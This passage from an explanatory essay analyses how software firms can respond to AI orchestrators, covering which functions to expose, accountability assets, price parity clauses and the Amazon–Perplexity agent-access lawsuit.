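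Sellers of business software have the most obvious reason to fear AI orchestrators, but there is little published evidence that they have lost sales. ERP Today's *OpenAI Expands Enterprise AI Push with Consulting Alliances and $50B Amazon Deal* describes investors selling software shares because customers might prefer agent platforms. It quotes a former product manager at the software company SAP, who wrote that OpenAI had told investors its agents would replace Salesforce and Adobe, among others. Months later, Salesforce and Adobe were both selling through OpenAI Marketplace. They still have their own customers, contracts and interfaces, so they would lose little at present if they left the marketplace.

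The share of traffic that comes from assistants is not a reliable measure of how much news publishers depend on them. An assistant may answer a question from an article without sending the publisher a visitor, so a low share could be a sign of lost readers rather than independence.

Small firms that built a product for ChatGPT and never had customers anywhere else are the most likely to meet the definition already. They get all their business through one orchestrator, and their users may not remember their names. The contract-review firm would join them if it closed its website and went headless, even if ChatGPT sent it only a few hundred agreements a month.

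## Deciding which capabilities to expose and which to keep

Many investors would still advise the contract-review firm to go headless. Mayfield, a venture capital company, tells founders in *The Rise of Personalized and Headless Software in the AI Era* to stop planning products around interface features. It warns that agents will bypass any product they can't call by the end of 2026.

There is a good case for this advice. The firm makes $1.50 on each review after the cost of serving it. If its website costs $30,000 a month, including designers and support staff, closing the site would pay for itself unless the firm lost more than 20,000 reviews a month. An orchestrator might bring in more customers than the firm lost, and the firm's engineers could spend all their time making the reviews more accurate. Hydari and Muzaffar accept these advantages and think the advice is right for some firms,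 but they argue that it would destroy others, because a firm that gives up its interface may also give up the records and approvals its customers were paying for without realizing it.

### What EMI lacked

EMI developed the CT scanner, but companies such as General Electric and Siemens were better placed to build a business on it because they had the factories, hospital sales teams and service engineers. David Teece used the case in 1986 to explain why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions. He used the term "complementary assets" for the other things a company needs to turn an invention into a usable product.

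Some of these assets are generic. Anyone can rent computing power, for example, so it gives the contract-review firm no advantage. A collection of past contracts is more specialised, but the firm's software could probably work with a different collection. Teece called an asset cospecialised when it and the invention depend on each other, as with a system in which lawyers review and sign the software's findings. The lawyers get through more work because the software prepares the findings, and customers can rely on the findings because lawyers have reviewed them.

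These assets matter more when an invention is easy to copy. If the firm were the only one that could compare clauses reliably, it could charge well for comparison without employing any lawyers. But it has to earn its money from something a general-purpose model can't supply if the model can compare clauses nearly as well from an ordinary prompt.

Hydari and Muzaffar think the capability worth keeping is often accountability. They define accountability assets as complementary assets that make an AI-supported output legitimate, open to audit and review, and assignable to a responsible party. Examples are evidence trails, review procedures, professional sign-off and authoritative records. A list of unusual clauses in a contract helps a lawyer decide what to read next, even if nobody knows how the software produced it. If a dispute arises two years later over why the company signed, the list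 is of little use without a record of which terms the software used and who approved the exceptions. A firm that controls such records also has more reason to improve them, as Hart's theory of ownership predicts.

### Who can check the work and who answers for it

Hydari and Muzaffar's rule for dividing up a product depends on verification cost and whether responsibility is transferable. Verification cost is what it takes to establish that an output is correct, complete and safe to act on. Responsibility is transferable if a contract, a warranty, insurance or professional practice can make another party answer for mistakes.

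They expect a firm to sell a function as a component that any agent can call if checking is cheap and responsibility can be transferred. Otherwise, they expect the function to stay in an integrated product, together with its evidence, review and sign-off. A firm with functions of both sorts would split its product, a strategy they call dual-track. The rule applies to each function separately, so it doesn't determine a single strategy for all law firms or all software companies.

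The table applies the rule to a 30-page supplier agreement. The times are invented, and the customer's lawyer costs $2 a minute.

| Function | Time by hand | Time to check | Who answers for a mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause extraction | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | The firm, through a refund or warranty | Sell by the call |
| Comparison with the customer's standard terms | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | The firm, if it promises accuracy | Sell by the call, but keep the approved terms |
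| Drafting new wording | 60 minutes | 25 minutes | The lawyer who adopts the draft | Sell by the call, as a draft |
| Signed legal advice | 180 minutes | 150 minutes | The lawyer who signs | Keep |

Clause extraction is a harder decision than it looks, because the customer's saving depends on not having to search for missed clauses. A customer who pays $2 for the call and spends $6 on three minutes of checking avoids $60 of work, saving $52. But three minutes is only enough to check the clauses the tool found. To find one it missed, the lawyer would have to read the whole agreement, which would eliminate the saving.

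Statistics can replace most of that reading. Suppose tests show that the tool misses an important clause in 1% of agreements, and that each miss costs the customer $2,000 on average. The expected loss is $20 an agreement, which still leaves a saving of $32. If the tool missed a clause in 3% of agreements, the expected loss would be $60, and the customer would do better to have a careful lawyer extract the clauses. The firm could also promise to pay for the tool's misses and charge $20 more. The customer's expected saving would be the same, but she would no longer have to judge the tool's error rate. Hydari and Muzaffar call this a component strategy with assurance.

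Contract comparison is also suitable for sale by the call, as long as the firm uses the customer's current terms. The customer may have changed its position on liability last month, or allowed one supplier an exception. The firm should therefore keep the approved terms and the history of exceptions in its own system, and let the orchestrator request a comparison against them.

Whether to expose a capability depends heavily on where one function ends and the next begins, as legal drafting shows. The firm can't take over a lawyer's professional responsibility for the wording she uses, so a strict reading of the rule would keep drafting inside the integrated product. Hydari and Muzaffar avoid this by treating the draft and the final legal document as separate outputs. The lawyer reviews and edits the draft and is responsible for it however it was produced, so she can buy it from anyone.

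Signed legal advice is the clearest example of a function a firm should keep. Checking it takes another lawyer almost as long as writing it, and whoever signed it remains responsible. The firm can still offer the service through an orchestrator. Hydari and Muzaffar suggest letting the orchestrator submit the documents, request a review, check its progress and collect the signed result with a record of the evidence. The firm's lawyers decide what evidence they need, do the review and sign in the firm's own system.

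This arrangement is safer than letting the orchestrator manage the review. Suppose the orchestrator sends the firm's lawyer the main agreement but leaves out an annex that removes the limit on liability. The lawyer approves what she received, and the customer accepts the advice in the chat. The customer may blame the firm, but the record of which documents the orchestrator had and which it sent belongs to the orchestrator's owner.

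After the split, the contract-review firm would run two different businesses. Its callable functions would compete on accuracy, speed and price, and would become less profitable as general models got better at the same work. Its signed advice would compete on trust. Hydari and Muzaffar warn against pricing the advice like the functions. A $2 call would pay for no more than about a minute of a lawyer's time.

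### Rules hidden in prompts

Breaking up a product can also create work for the customer. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of governed software and into prompts, saved tasks and agent instructions. Someone eventually has to find those rules, test them and reconcile them with official policy.

For example, a customer might have a rule that its finance director must approve any contract with liability above $1 million. In the contract-review firm's product, this rule is one setting, with an owner and a history of changes. If the customer moves its reviews to an orchestrator, 40 employees might each write the rule into their own instructions. When the customer lowers the limit to $500,000, someone has to find and change all 40. If ten employees keep the old version, their agents will keep passing contracts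 that the finance director should have seen, and the customer will still be responsible for those contracts and any losses from them.

The firm could respond to rule debt by selling a shared register that records who owns each rule, tests changes to the rules and logs how agents apply them. But an orchestrator's owner could sell one too, and might find it easier to persuade employees to use a register built into their assistant.

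The older software was not always well governed either. *Is Software Losing Its Head?* (Amble, 2026) describes rules that administrators built into sales systems over many years and recorded nowhere else, such as which discounts can skip the finance department at the end of a quarter. These rules are hard to understand, but at least they are in one system. Nobody has measured whether agents make the problem worse. Hydari and Muzaffar suggest counting the undocumented prompts that compliance audits uncover and the agent decisions that have no policy owner.

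### A warning about two medicines

A hospital's agent could send a patient's list of medicines to an outside service, which returns a warning if two of them are dangerous together. The service looks like a component because a pharmacist can check a warning against a reference work in a minute or two, but the absence of a warning is harder to check. The agent may have left out a medicine that another clinic prescribed, and the severity of the risk may depend on how well the patient's kidneys work. The doctor remains responsible for the treatment either way.

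Hydari and Muzaffar include medication-interaction checks among the clinical functions that can already be components, but elsewhere list them among functions that may become callable once regulators, hospitals and insurers have suitable arrangements in place. Both classifications are reasonable, because the same warning can be a fact that a doctor looks up or part of a recommendation to change the treatment.

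The hospital could call the outside service but keep a record of the medicines it sent, the version of the guidelines the service used and what the doctor did about the warning. Hydari and Muzaffar would count this as an integrated strategy, because the hospital keeps control of the evidence and the decision. If the hospital kept no such records, they would count the same call as a component. This makes their theory hard to test, because a researcher can't tell from the call alone which strategy the hospital is following.

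Hydari and Muzaffar also discuss older clinical tools that ran in a separate window. Doctors had to enter data twice, and the tools often left no record in the system where doctors made their decisions. Hydari and Muzaffar see the tools' limited use as consistent with their theory, but doctors might have avoided them just because entering data twice is tedious.

### Testing the theory

Hydari and Muzaffar have no data on whether companies that follow their rule do better. To test it, researchers could record how long experts take to check each function and who is liable for mistakes, before looking at which functions companies sell by the call and how much they earn from each. They would also have to separate the effect of accountability from that of ordinary switching costs, because customers may stay with an integrated product only to avoid the work of moving.

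Better models are likely to make checking easier. Hydari and Muzaffar expect this to turn more functions into components in cases where checking is hard only because nobody has built good tests. They expect checking to remain hard where the output is a matter of professional judgement.

*The Headless Firm* models a different difficulty, which arises when several suppliers work on one job. The cost of checking the job is

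*bk*ᵞ + *dqk*².

*k* is the number of suppliers. The first part is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. If suppliers can share the same tests, γ is below 1, and doubling the number of suppliers less than doubles this cost. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results agree, and *q* is the fraction of suppliers for which agreement matters. In a contract job, for instance, the liability limit in the new wording might have to match the company's insurance records.

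With the invented values *b* = $4, *d* = $1 and γ = 0.5, checking a job costs $9.60 with four suppliers and $20.10 with nine if *q* is 0.1. If *q* is 0.5, the costs are $16 and $52.50. The model therefore predicts that headless firms will do well where agents mostly read information or make changes that people can undo, and badly in core accounting ledgers and safety-critical control systems. This prediction is also untested, and the model comes from the founders of a company that builds infrastructure for business agents.

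A better model could reduce *b* and *d*, but orchestrators cannot yet check work reliably. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models often accepted corrupted results from their tools. Easier checking would also remove only one of the two obstacles, because a lawyer who files a brief is responsible for it even if software has verified every citation correctly.

An orchestrator's owner could deal with the other obstacle by hiring lawyers, buying insurance or acquiring a firm that already has both. Hydari and Muzaffar doubt that it has much reason to, because a general planning system is useful in every field, while a system for recording audit evidence is of no use to a hospital. But this depends on the size of the field. If a system for reviewing and signing contracts cost $6 million a year to run, it would add $5 to the cost of each contract for a company that handled 1.2 million a year,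 and $500 for one that handled 12,000. ChatGPT or Claude could reach the larger number much more easily than a specialist. Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge that their theory takes the orchestrator's behaviour as given, so it doesn't predict when an orchestrator would make this investment.

The orchestrator's owner could also pay a partner to take responsibility for the advice. Many qualified lawyers can sign advice, so being able to do so would not put the contract-review firm in a strong position. Its record of a customer's exceptions and past decisions would be harder to replace.

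Sometimes the customer already has the accountability assets. A large company's own lawyer may approve every contract and keep the records, so she needs only extraction, comparison and drafts from outside. Under Hydari and Muzaffar's rule, final approval would still stay in an integrated system, but the customer would own that system and the contract-review firm would earn nothing from it.

### Document review and robo-advice

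Accountability has already moved in some professional work. In large lawsuits, lawyers used to read huge numbers of documents to find relevant ones. Software now does much of the sorting, and lawyers can check samples of its work. Hydari and Muzaffar cite this as a task that became easier to separate from the rest of a professional service as its outputs became standard and statistical checks became acceptable.

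Their other example is robo-advisers, which use algorithms to manage people's investments. Software took over much of the work, but the companies that run it are still responsible for the result, as registered investment advisers with a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. In 2017, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission set out what they expected of these companies, including how they should explain their services, collect information about clients and oversee their algorithms.

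This is little comfort to an established specialist, because the responsible company can be a new one. A robo-adviser doesn't need a traditional adviser to approve each portfolio, and an AI company that became a legal provider might not need the contract-review firm.

Hydari and Muzaffar expect these changes to affect who does the work before they affect who is responsible for it. If failures then show that the work was harder to check than people thought, they expect customers to respond first by demanding better evidence and sign-off, rather than by giving up the outside tools. For the contract-review firm, a series of expensive mistakes by cheap reviewers could therefore increase demand for signed advice, while most customers kept paying per call for clause extraction.

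### What Salesforce opened and SAP restricted

Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer and sales records, launched Headless 360 on April 15, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents* (2026). Headless 360 lets agents use Salesforce's capabilities through MCP, command lines and application programming interfaces (APIs), which other programs can call.

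Salesforce gave up less than the word "headless" suggests. It kept its own apps and its messaging product, Slack, and according to Amble, most of the APIs had existed for years. Salesforce argued that a bare database wouldn't show an agent that a customer had an urgent complaint open or a renewal due in 30 days. Agents that work through Salesforce get this information and have to follow the approval steps and permissions that the customer has already set up.

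In August, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that agents' calls to its software had risen sixfold and that customer losses were close to a record low. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) also describes a new plugin that lets salespeople work with Salesforce from inside Claude. These results are encouraging for Salesforce, but they came less than five months after the launch, when many customers on annual contracts had not yet had a chance to leave.

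More use by agents doesn't necessarily bring a software company more money. Willison (2026) expects headless software to disrupt per-user pricing. A customer that pays $100 a month for each of 50 employees spends $5,000 a month. If agents let it cut its log-ins to 20, its bill falls to $2,000 unless the software company also charges for the agents. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reports that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step towards charging for their use.

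SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026) reports interviews with Salesforce customers by the research company Qualitate. Among those who had modelled or experienced the cost of headless access, 75% expected to spend more on Salesforce. This figure is difficult to interpret because they may have expected to do more with Salesforce, or to pay extra for work they already did. Most of the organisations were still running pilots of Salesforce's own agents.

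In December, Salesforce stopped publishing revenue for those agents and instead gave the number of tasks they had completed. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number at 7.2 billion in one quarter, up from 4 billion in the previous one. The figure doesn't show how much customers paid, or how much outside agents such as Claude contributed.

SAP, whose software handles companies' accounts, purchasing and payroll, allows autonomous AI agents to connect only through an architecture it endorses, according to its summary of its new API policy (SAP, 2026). The policy also limits large-scale copying of data. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, promised to provide APIs but said the company had to slow down traffic when millions of calls arrived, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*.

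Customers and analysts objected to SAP's new API policy. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, accepted that SAP had legitimate security concerns but thought the policy could make it harder for customers to plan. In *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), Forrester urged companies to push back before enforcement began on June 9.

SAP's restrictions may also be hard to enforce. At a conference that autumn, Salesforce showed an agent entering suppliers into SAP by itself. Salesforce said the agent had used SAP's ordinary screens, as a person would, instead of calling the protected APIs. Experts disagreed about whether this broke the policy, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report. A later section discusses what the law lets companies like SAP refuse.

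The different approaches are partly consistent with Hydari and Muzaffar's theory. Amble, who works for a venture capital company, thinks accounting systems are harder to replace than sales systems because auditors and regulators rely on accounting records. That gives SAP more freedom to refuse agents without losing customers. But under SAP's policy, access depends on whether an agent uses an architecture SAP endorses, whereas under Hydari and Muzaffar's rule it depends on the task. The rule would let any authorised agent look up a delivery date, and would reserve strict controls for actions such as approving a payment.

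Smaller specialists have fewer choices. Hydari and Muzaffar cite Hyperscience and Rossum, which built complete document-processing products whose core functions larger systems can now call. The procurement software company Coupa bought Rossum in May 2026, so even a successful component may not remain an independent business. The contract-review firm couldn't follow SAP and refuse to let agents call its clause extraction. Customers don't depend on the firm for their accounts, and an orchestrator could call one of its three competitors instead.

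## Selling through several orchestrators and keeping direct customers

The contract-review firm can't turn orchestrators away because it is too easy to replace, but it can sell through several of them and keep its own website. Hydari and Muzaffar recommend doing both. They also advise firms to invest most in things that hold their value on any platform, such as test sets, review procedures and customers' trust.

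### What a shared standard saves

MCP lets the firm use one server for several orchestrators. An extension called MCP Apps lets it reuse the panels that appear inside a chat, so the firm doesn't have to build its table of marked-up clauses twice. According to Anthropic's *Building cross-platform MCP Apps*, one codebase can run in both Claude and ChatGPT. The developer registers each tool once, and the software generates the settings each platform needs.

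Certain file pickers and pop-up windows still work only in ChatGPT, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Apps vs OpenAI Apps SDK*. In *MCP Apps in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advises developers to use its extensions only where the shared standard has no equivalent. But in *MCP Apps open standard migration* (2026), a developer who wanted to avoid the extensions reported having to add an OpenAI setting before some resources would appear in the published app. OpenAI also keeps adding features. In March 2026 it let apps open files from a user's ChatGPT library, which a contract reviewer would probably want to support.

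Platforms that share a standard still run their own reviews. Anthropic's *Review criteria* covers how developers divide, name and describe their tools, and its *What is MCP?* warns that meeting Anthropic's standards doesn't guarantee a place in the directory. A firm might have to rename a tool to satisfy Anthropic. If it uses the same server for ChatGPT, the new name could also change how often ChatGPT's model picks the tool.

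### Games on more than one console

Video game makers have long had to decide how far to adapt a game to each platform. *Platform Architecture and Quality Trade-offs of Multihoming Complements* (Cennamo, Ozalp and Kretschmer, 2018) found that games sold on several consoles were lower in quality on the more complex ones. Games designed for one console were also lower in quality when later released on others.

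*Platform Architecture, Multihoming and Complement Quality* (Ozalp and Cennamo, 2017), an earlier version of the research, measured the gap using critics' scores for US games from 1999 to 2010. It compared versions of the same game, so a game's general quality couldn't explain the difference. Games that outside developers released on every console at once, without licensed middleware, scored about 1.0 point lower (out of 100) on the PlayStation 2 than on simpler consoles, and 2.6 points lower on the PlayStation 3.

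Middleware, which translates a game into code for each console, is the closest equivalent in video games to a shared protocol. Ozalp and Cennamo found no good evidence that it reduced the gap in scores between the complex console and the simpler ones. Releasing a game later on the complex console did narrow the gap, but only because late versions lost even more points on the simpler consoles. They estimated that, compared with an on-time version for a simpler console, a version released 100 days late scored about 4.0 points lower on the PlayStation 3, the complex console, and 4.6 points lower on another simple console.

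These differences are small, and critics' scores don't measure sales. But small differences might matter more on an orchestrator, because it can send the next contract to a rival whose tool works slightly better with its model, while someone who owns only a PlayStation 3 can't play the better Xbox version.

### Why a second orchestrator may not replace the first

In the earlier example, the firm made $10,000 a month from 40,000 ChatGPT calls, then lost $20,000 a month after a model update halved the number of calls. Suppose it had also been getting a combined 10,000 calls a month from Claude and Gemini. At $1.50 a call, those would bring in $15,000. If testing, reviews and adaptation for the two platforms cost $10,000, the firm would gain $5,000 a month from them, reducing its loss after the update to $15,000. It would need 20,000 calls a month from the two platforms to break even.

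The firm is also unlikely to win back its lost ChatGPT customers through Claude. Most people use only one AI app, which creates a competitive bottleneck. Even those who use both have little reason to move their contracts to Claude, because ChatGPT still gets the contracts reviewed by a different tool. Selling through several orchestrators therefore spreads the firm's risk but puts little pressure on OpenAI to treat the firm better. The pressure would be greater if customers cared which firm reviewed their contracts.

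### How a little-used website limits fees

A firm can benefit from its own website even if nine in ten customers never visit it. The site gives the firm a better fallback if it leaves an orchestrator, and it also limits what the orchestrator can charge.

In the earlier example, customers pay $2.50 for a review and the orchestrator keeps 20%. If it raised its share to 30%, its income from 40,000 reviews a month would rise from $20,000 to $30,000. But the firm could then offer reviews on its website for $2.25. Customers would save 25 cents, and the firm would keep $2.25 before the cost of running the site, instead of $1.75. If more than a third of the customers moved, the orchestrator would earn less than it did at 20%. So the number of customers who know about the website and would move to it for a lower price matters more than the number who use it now.

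An orchestrator could use a price parity clause to stop a seller from charging less elsewhere than on the platform. Booking.com used such clauses with hotels for years. A wide clause covers every other way of selling a room. A narrow one lets the hotel charge less on rival booking sites or over the phone, but not on its own website.

According to DW, Booking.com argued that the clauses prevented free-riding, in which a guest finds a hotel on its site and then books directly with the hotel. This concern is reasonable, because a booking site has to earn back what it spends on building a search tool. An orchestrator could make the same argument about a customer who discovers the contract-review firm in a chat. But the clauses also protect high commissions. *Broad and Narrow Price Parity Agreements* (Klopack and Pierri, 2026) puts Booking.com's at 15% to 20%. Under a wide clause, a rival that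 charged hotels 10% would struggle to attract guests, because hotels couldn't pass the saving on in lower prices.

### What hotels did when they could charge less

France banned both kinds of price parity clause in 2015. *The Price Effects of Prohibiting Price Parity Clauses* (Ma, Mantovani and colleagues, 2026) compared French hotels with hotels in six other European countries, using sales records from 166 hotels in three large groups. The ban had no significant effect on prices on booking sites or the hotels' own websites, but prices for rooms booked by phone, email or in person fell by 5.3%, or about €8.50 a booking. Compared with the other countries, booking sites' share of sales fell by 2.1% and that of these offline bookings rose by 4.6%.

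These hotels already had a strong direct business. Offline bookings made up about 46% of the nights they sold, and booking sites only 18%. A firm that gets most of its work through ChatGPT has far fewer direct customers to offer a discount to.

The hotels may have avoided open discounts for fear of dropping in the search results. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research showing that booking sites moved hotels down the list if they charged less elsewhere. Some sites also ran preferred-partner programmes that gave hotels top placement if they kept their prices equal. Hospitality Net's *Europe killed the parity clause. Parity didn't die* argues that a booking site doesn't need to check prices to have this effect. If it ranks hotels by how many visitors book, a hotel with a cheaper website will lose bookings on the platform and move down the list. This is an opinion article and doesn't measure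 the effect. An orchestrator that ranked tools by completed purchases could produce the same result. The contract-review firm would get fewer calls and might not connect the drop with its discount.

Many hotels get around this by offering lower prices only to loyalty club members, according to Hospitality Net's *Booking's Countermove to Price Disparities of Hotel Websites*. The contract-review firm could similarly show its discount only to customers who log in.

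Evidence from other countries also suggests modest effects. Klopack and Pierri studied six rule changes across Europe. Weakening the clauses without banning them cut hotel prices by about 1.5%, and moving from narrow clauses to a full ban cut them by up to another 4%, depending on the country. Full bans didn't consistently fill more rooms, and revenue per room generally fell. Hotels could still have gained overall if they paid less commission. In countries with full bans, booking sites' share of bookings grew much more slowly between 2013 and 2019, so hotels there became less dependent on the sites than they might have been.

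Some hotels used their new freedom more than others. *Online Platform Price Parity Clauses* (Mantovani, Piga and Reggiani, 2020) found that hotels with a more complex organisation cut their Booking.com prices more. *Price-Parity Clauses for Hotel Room Booking* (Ennis, Ivaldi and Lagos, 2023) found that direct bookings became relatively cheaper at mid-range and luxury hotels, but not at budget ones. A small contract reviewer could have the same difficulty as a budget hotel, because running a separate sales channel takes staff and marketing.

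### Keeping the best products off the platform

A firm can also give customers a reason to buy directly by selling some products only through its own channels. Wang and Miller (2020), in *Complementors' engagement in an ecosystem*, studied which books publishers sold on Amazon's Kindle. Publishers generally offered books in high demand as e-books, which saved them the cost of handling printed copies. But large publishers were more likely than small ones to withhold some of their highest-earning books from Kindle.

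Wang and Miller think holding back e-books helped keep printed books profitable as an alternative to Amazon. They got the idea from the record label Big Machine, which removed Taylor Swift's songs from Spotify in 2014 but left Tim McGraw's there. Bargaining may not be the only reason, since a publisher might hold back an e-book simply because it makes more money on the hardback.

The contract-review firm could offer standard reviews in ChatGPT and sell its most specialised work only on its website. But withholding that work from ChatGPT helps only if customers will go to the website for it. If the work brings in $10,000 a month through ChatGPT and three in ten customers would follow it there, the firm would lose $7,000 a month. A large publisher can also make Kindle less attractive by withholding a bestseller, whereas few ChatGPT users would notice that one contract reviewer was missing.

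### Becoming an orchestrator

Some software companies want to run the orchestrator themselves. Constellation Research's *Every vendor wants to be your AI agent orchestrator* (2025) describes attempts by Salesforce, SAP, IBM and ServiceNow. Each wants its customers to manage all their agents through its own system, including agents from other suppliers.

Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow start with advantages that the contract-review firm lacks. Salesforce and SAP hold records that agents need, and their customers' employees already work in their software. SAP can also restrict rival agents' access to its systems, as far as the law allows. ServiceNow has long connected other companies' systems, and it has announced links to data in SAP, Workday and the big cloud services.

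Constellation Research reports that large companies want a single system to manage their agents, so most suppliers competing for any one customer will lose. Buyers also want a neutral system, and they may doubt that Salesforce will treat SAP's tools as well as its own. Even an independent supplier may not stay neutral, because another software company can buy it. Salesforce now owns MuleSoft, which connects different companies' software.

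Large customers can also act as their own orchestrators. PepsiCo, which had more than 1,500 bots, agents and assistants, used IBM's software to build its own system for managing agents. Employees may still prefer to start work in Claude or ChatGPT, which is presumably why Salesforce offers a plugin for Claude while promoting its own agents.

A smaller firm can try this within its own field. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Nesting Changes Platform Strategy* gives the example of Spotify, which works inside Sonos's app and Amazon's Alexa devices but also runs Spotify Connect, which device makers connect their products to. The contract-review firm could add an assistant to its website that calls a company register and an electronic signature service. This would need far less money than building a general orchestrator, but it would only work if customers start their contract work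 on the firm's website.

### Acting together

Hotels that signed Booking.com's parity clauses are now suing together to recover money. A Dutch foundation is bringing their claims in Amsterdam with the support of HOTREC, a federation of 46 national associations in 35 countries, according to HOTREC's *Sammelklage gegen Booking.com* (2026). The last group of hotels joined on October 30, 2026, bringing the total to 18,135, according to vimatisko.gr's *Booking.com* (2026). A joint lawsuit makes sense for hotels whose losses are too small to justify suing alone.

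Legal action is also slow. The claims cover clauses from 2004 to 2024, and the first hearing isn't expected until 2027. A 2024 ruling helped the hotels. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Online accommodation reservation platforms* (2024) explains that parity clauses don't, in principle, count as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions competition law allows because a legitimate business arrangement needs them. But no court has awarded the hotels damages, and Booking.com rejects their accusations (Jacobsen, 2026, *Over 18.000 hoteller lægger sag an mod hotelportal*). A contract-review firm that had lost half its calls could go out of business long before such a case ended.

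Firms could act faster by agreeing on prices together, but this would be legally dangerous. In 2010, five of the six largest book publishers switched at the same time to contracts that let them set the retail prices of their e-books, and the US Department of Justice sued them in 2012. De los Santos and Wildenbeest (2017), in *E-book Pricing and Vertical Restraints*, found that when the publishers gave up control of retail prices, prices of the affected e-books fell 18% at Amazon and 8% at Barnes & Noble. De los Santos, O'Brien and Wildenbeest (2016) estimated that even publishers of this size had less bargaining power than retailers.

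Contract reviewers could work together more safely on technical standards. They might propose a common format for a firm's record of completed reviews, or a way to identify a tool's provider across servers. This requires engineers' time more than market share, but it achieves little unless orchestrators adopt the result. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to support MCP Apps because it helps developers bring apps to both. They have less reason to accept a standard that would make it easier for tool providers to move. A technical standard also wouldn't normally decide which provider gets the work.

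### Which response suits which firm

A small tool with close substitutes should usually connect to several orchestrators through the shared standard and spend little on features that work on only one. At a profit of $1.50 a call, a ChatGPT-only feature that costs $15,000 has to bring in 10,000 extra calls to break even before OpenAI changes its model or its terms. The firm should also keep a basic website where customers can log in and buy again. Withholding the tool wouldn't gain the firm much, so its best hope of better terms is to become harder to replace. Hydari and Muzaffar suggest doing this with feedback, test results or access to data that competitors don't have. For a contract reviewer, that could mean publishing its error rate and promising to pay for missed clauses.

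A firm with a strong brand can rely more on customers asking for it by name, which takes the choice of tool away from the orchestrator. It can appear on every major orchestrator but require customers to use its own accounts, as Walmart does in ChatGPT. It can also keep some products or member discounts for its own website. The firm still has to advertise and deal with customers directly, because people who see only what the assistant tells them may gradually forget which firm supplied the answers.

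An owner of data or inventory that nobody else can supply has the most freedom to negotiate with orchestrators or refuse them. It should generally sell to several, since an exclusive deal would make it depend on one company's users. Its contracts should also limit copying, because an orchestrator that could store enough of the data might stop paying for it. Building its own orchestrator makes sense for the owner only if many people already do their daily work in the owner's software.

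A firm that owns something unique can still be in a weak position if customers will accept an alternative. Every hotel controls its own rooms, but a traveller who can't find one hotel on Booking.com can often book another on the same street. A legal publisher whose database contains rulings that lawyers can't find elsewhere is in a much stronger position, whichever assistant the lawyers use.

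## What the law lets each side refuse

An AI agent can log in with a customer's account and use a website without asking the site's owner. The contract-review firm might want to stop this, so that customers keep using its own pages. It might also want to stop an orchestrator from dropping its tool or favouring a rival's. US courts have begun to decide when a website can keep agents out. The rules on what an orchestrator owes its tool providers come mostly from cases and laws about search engines, app stores and online shops, and they apply only partly to companies like OpenAI.

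### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

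Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) argued that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also complained in the letter that Comet made shopping worse, for example because people couldn't add a product to a delivery they were already expecting.

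Perplexity replied that passwords stayed on the user's own computer and that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents. Its security concerns could be real and still serve its commercial interests, so such refusals are hard to judge from outside.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. Perplexity had its users' permission to enter their accounts, but the judge found it probably needed Amazon's permission too, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). By early April, the injunction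 was on hold while Perplexity appealed (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026).

### Why the court decided that the shopper does the accessing

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Amazon had shown the loss but not the unauthorized access, because the judges thought Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

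Suppose a shopper asks the Assistant to find a kettle. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as which link to click, and her browser follows the link. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, filed with four other organisations in support of Perplexity.

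The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person. It wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Since the shopper's own computer exchanged data with Amazon, she was the person who accessed Amazon's servers. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not count as entering them.

This reasoning is open to question because Perplexity's servers choose the clicks and the shopper may not be watching. Amazon argued that the Assistant does far more than an ordinary browser, while Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The court didn't choose between these descriptions.

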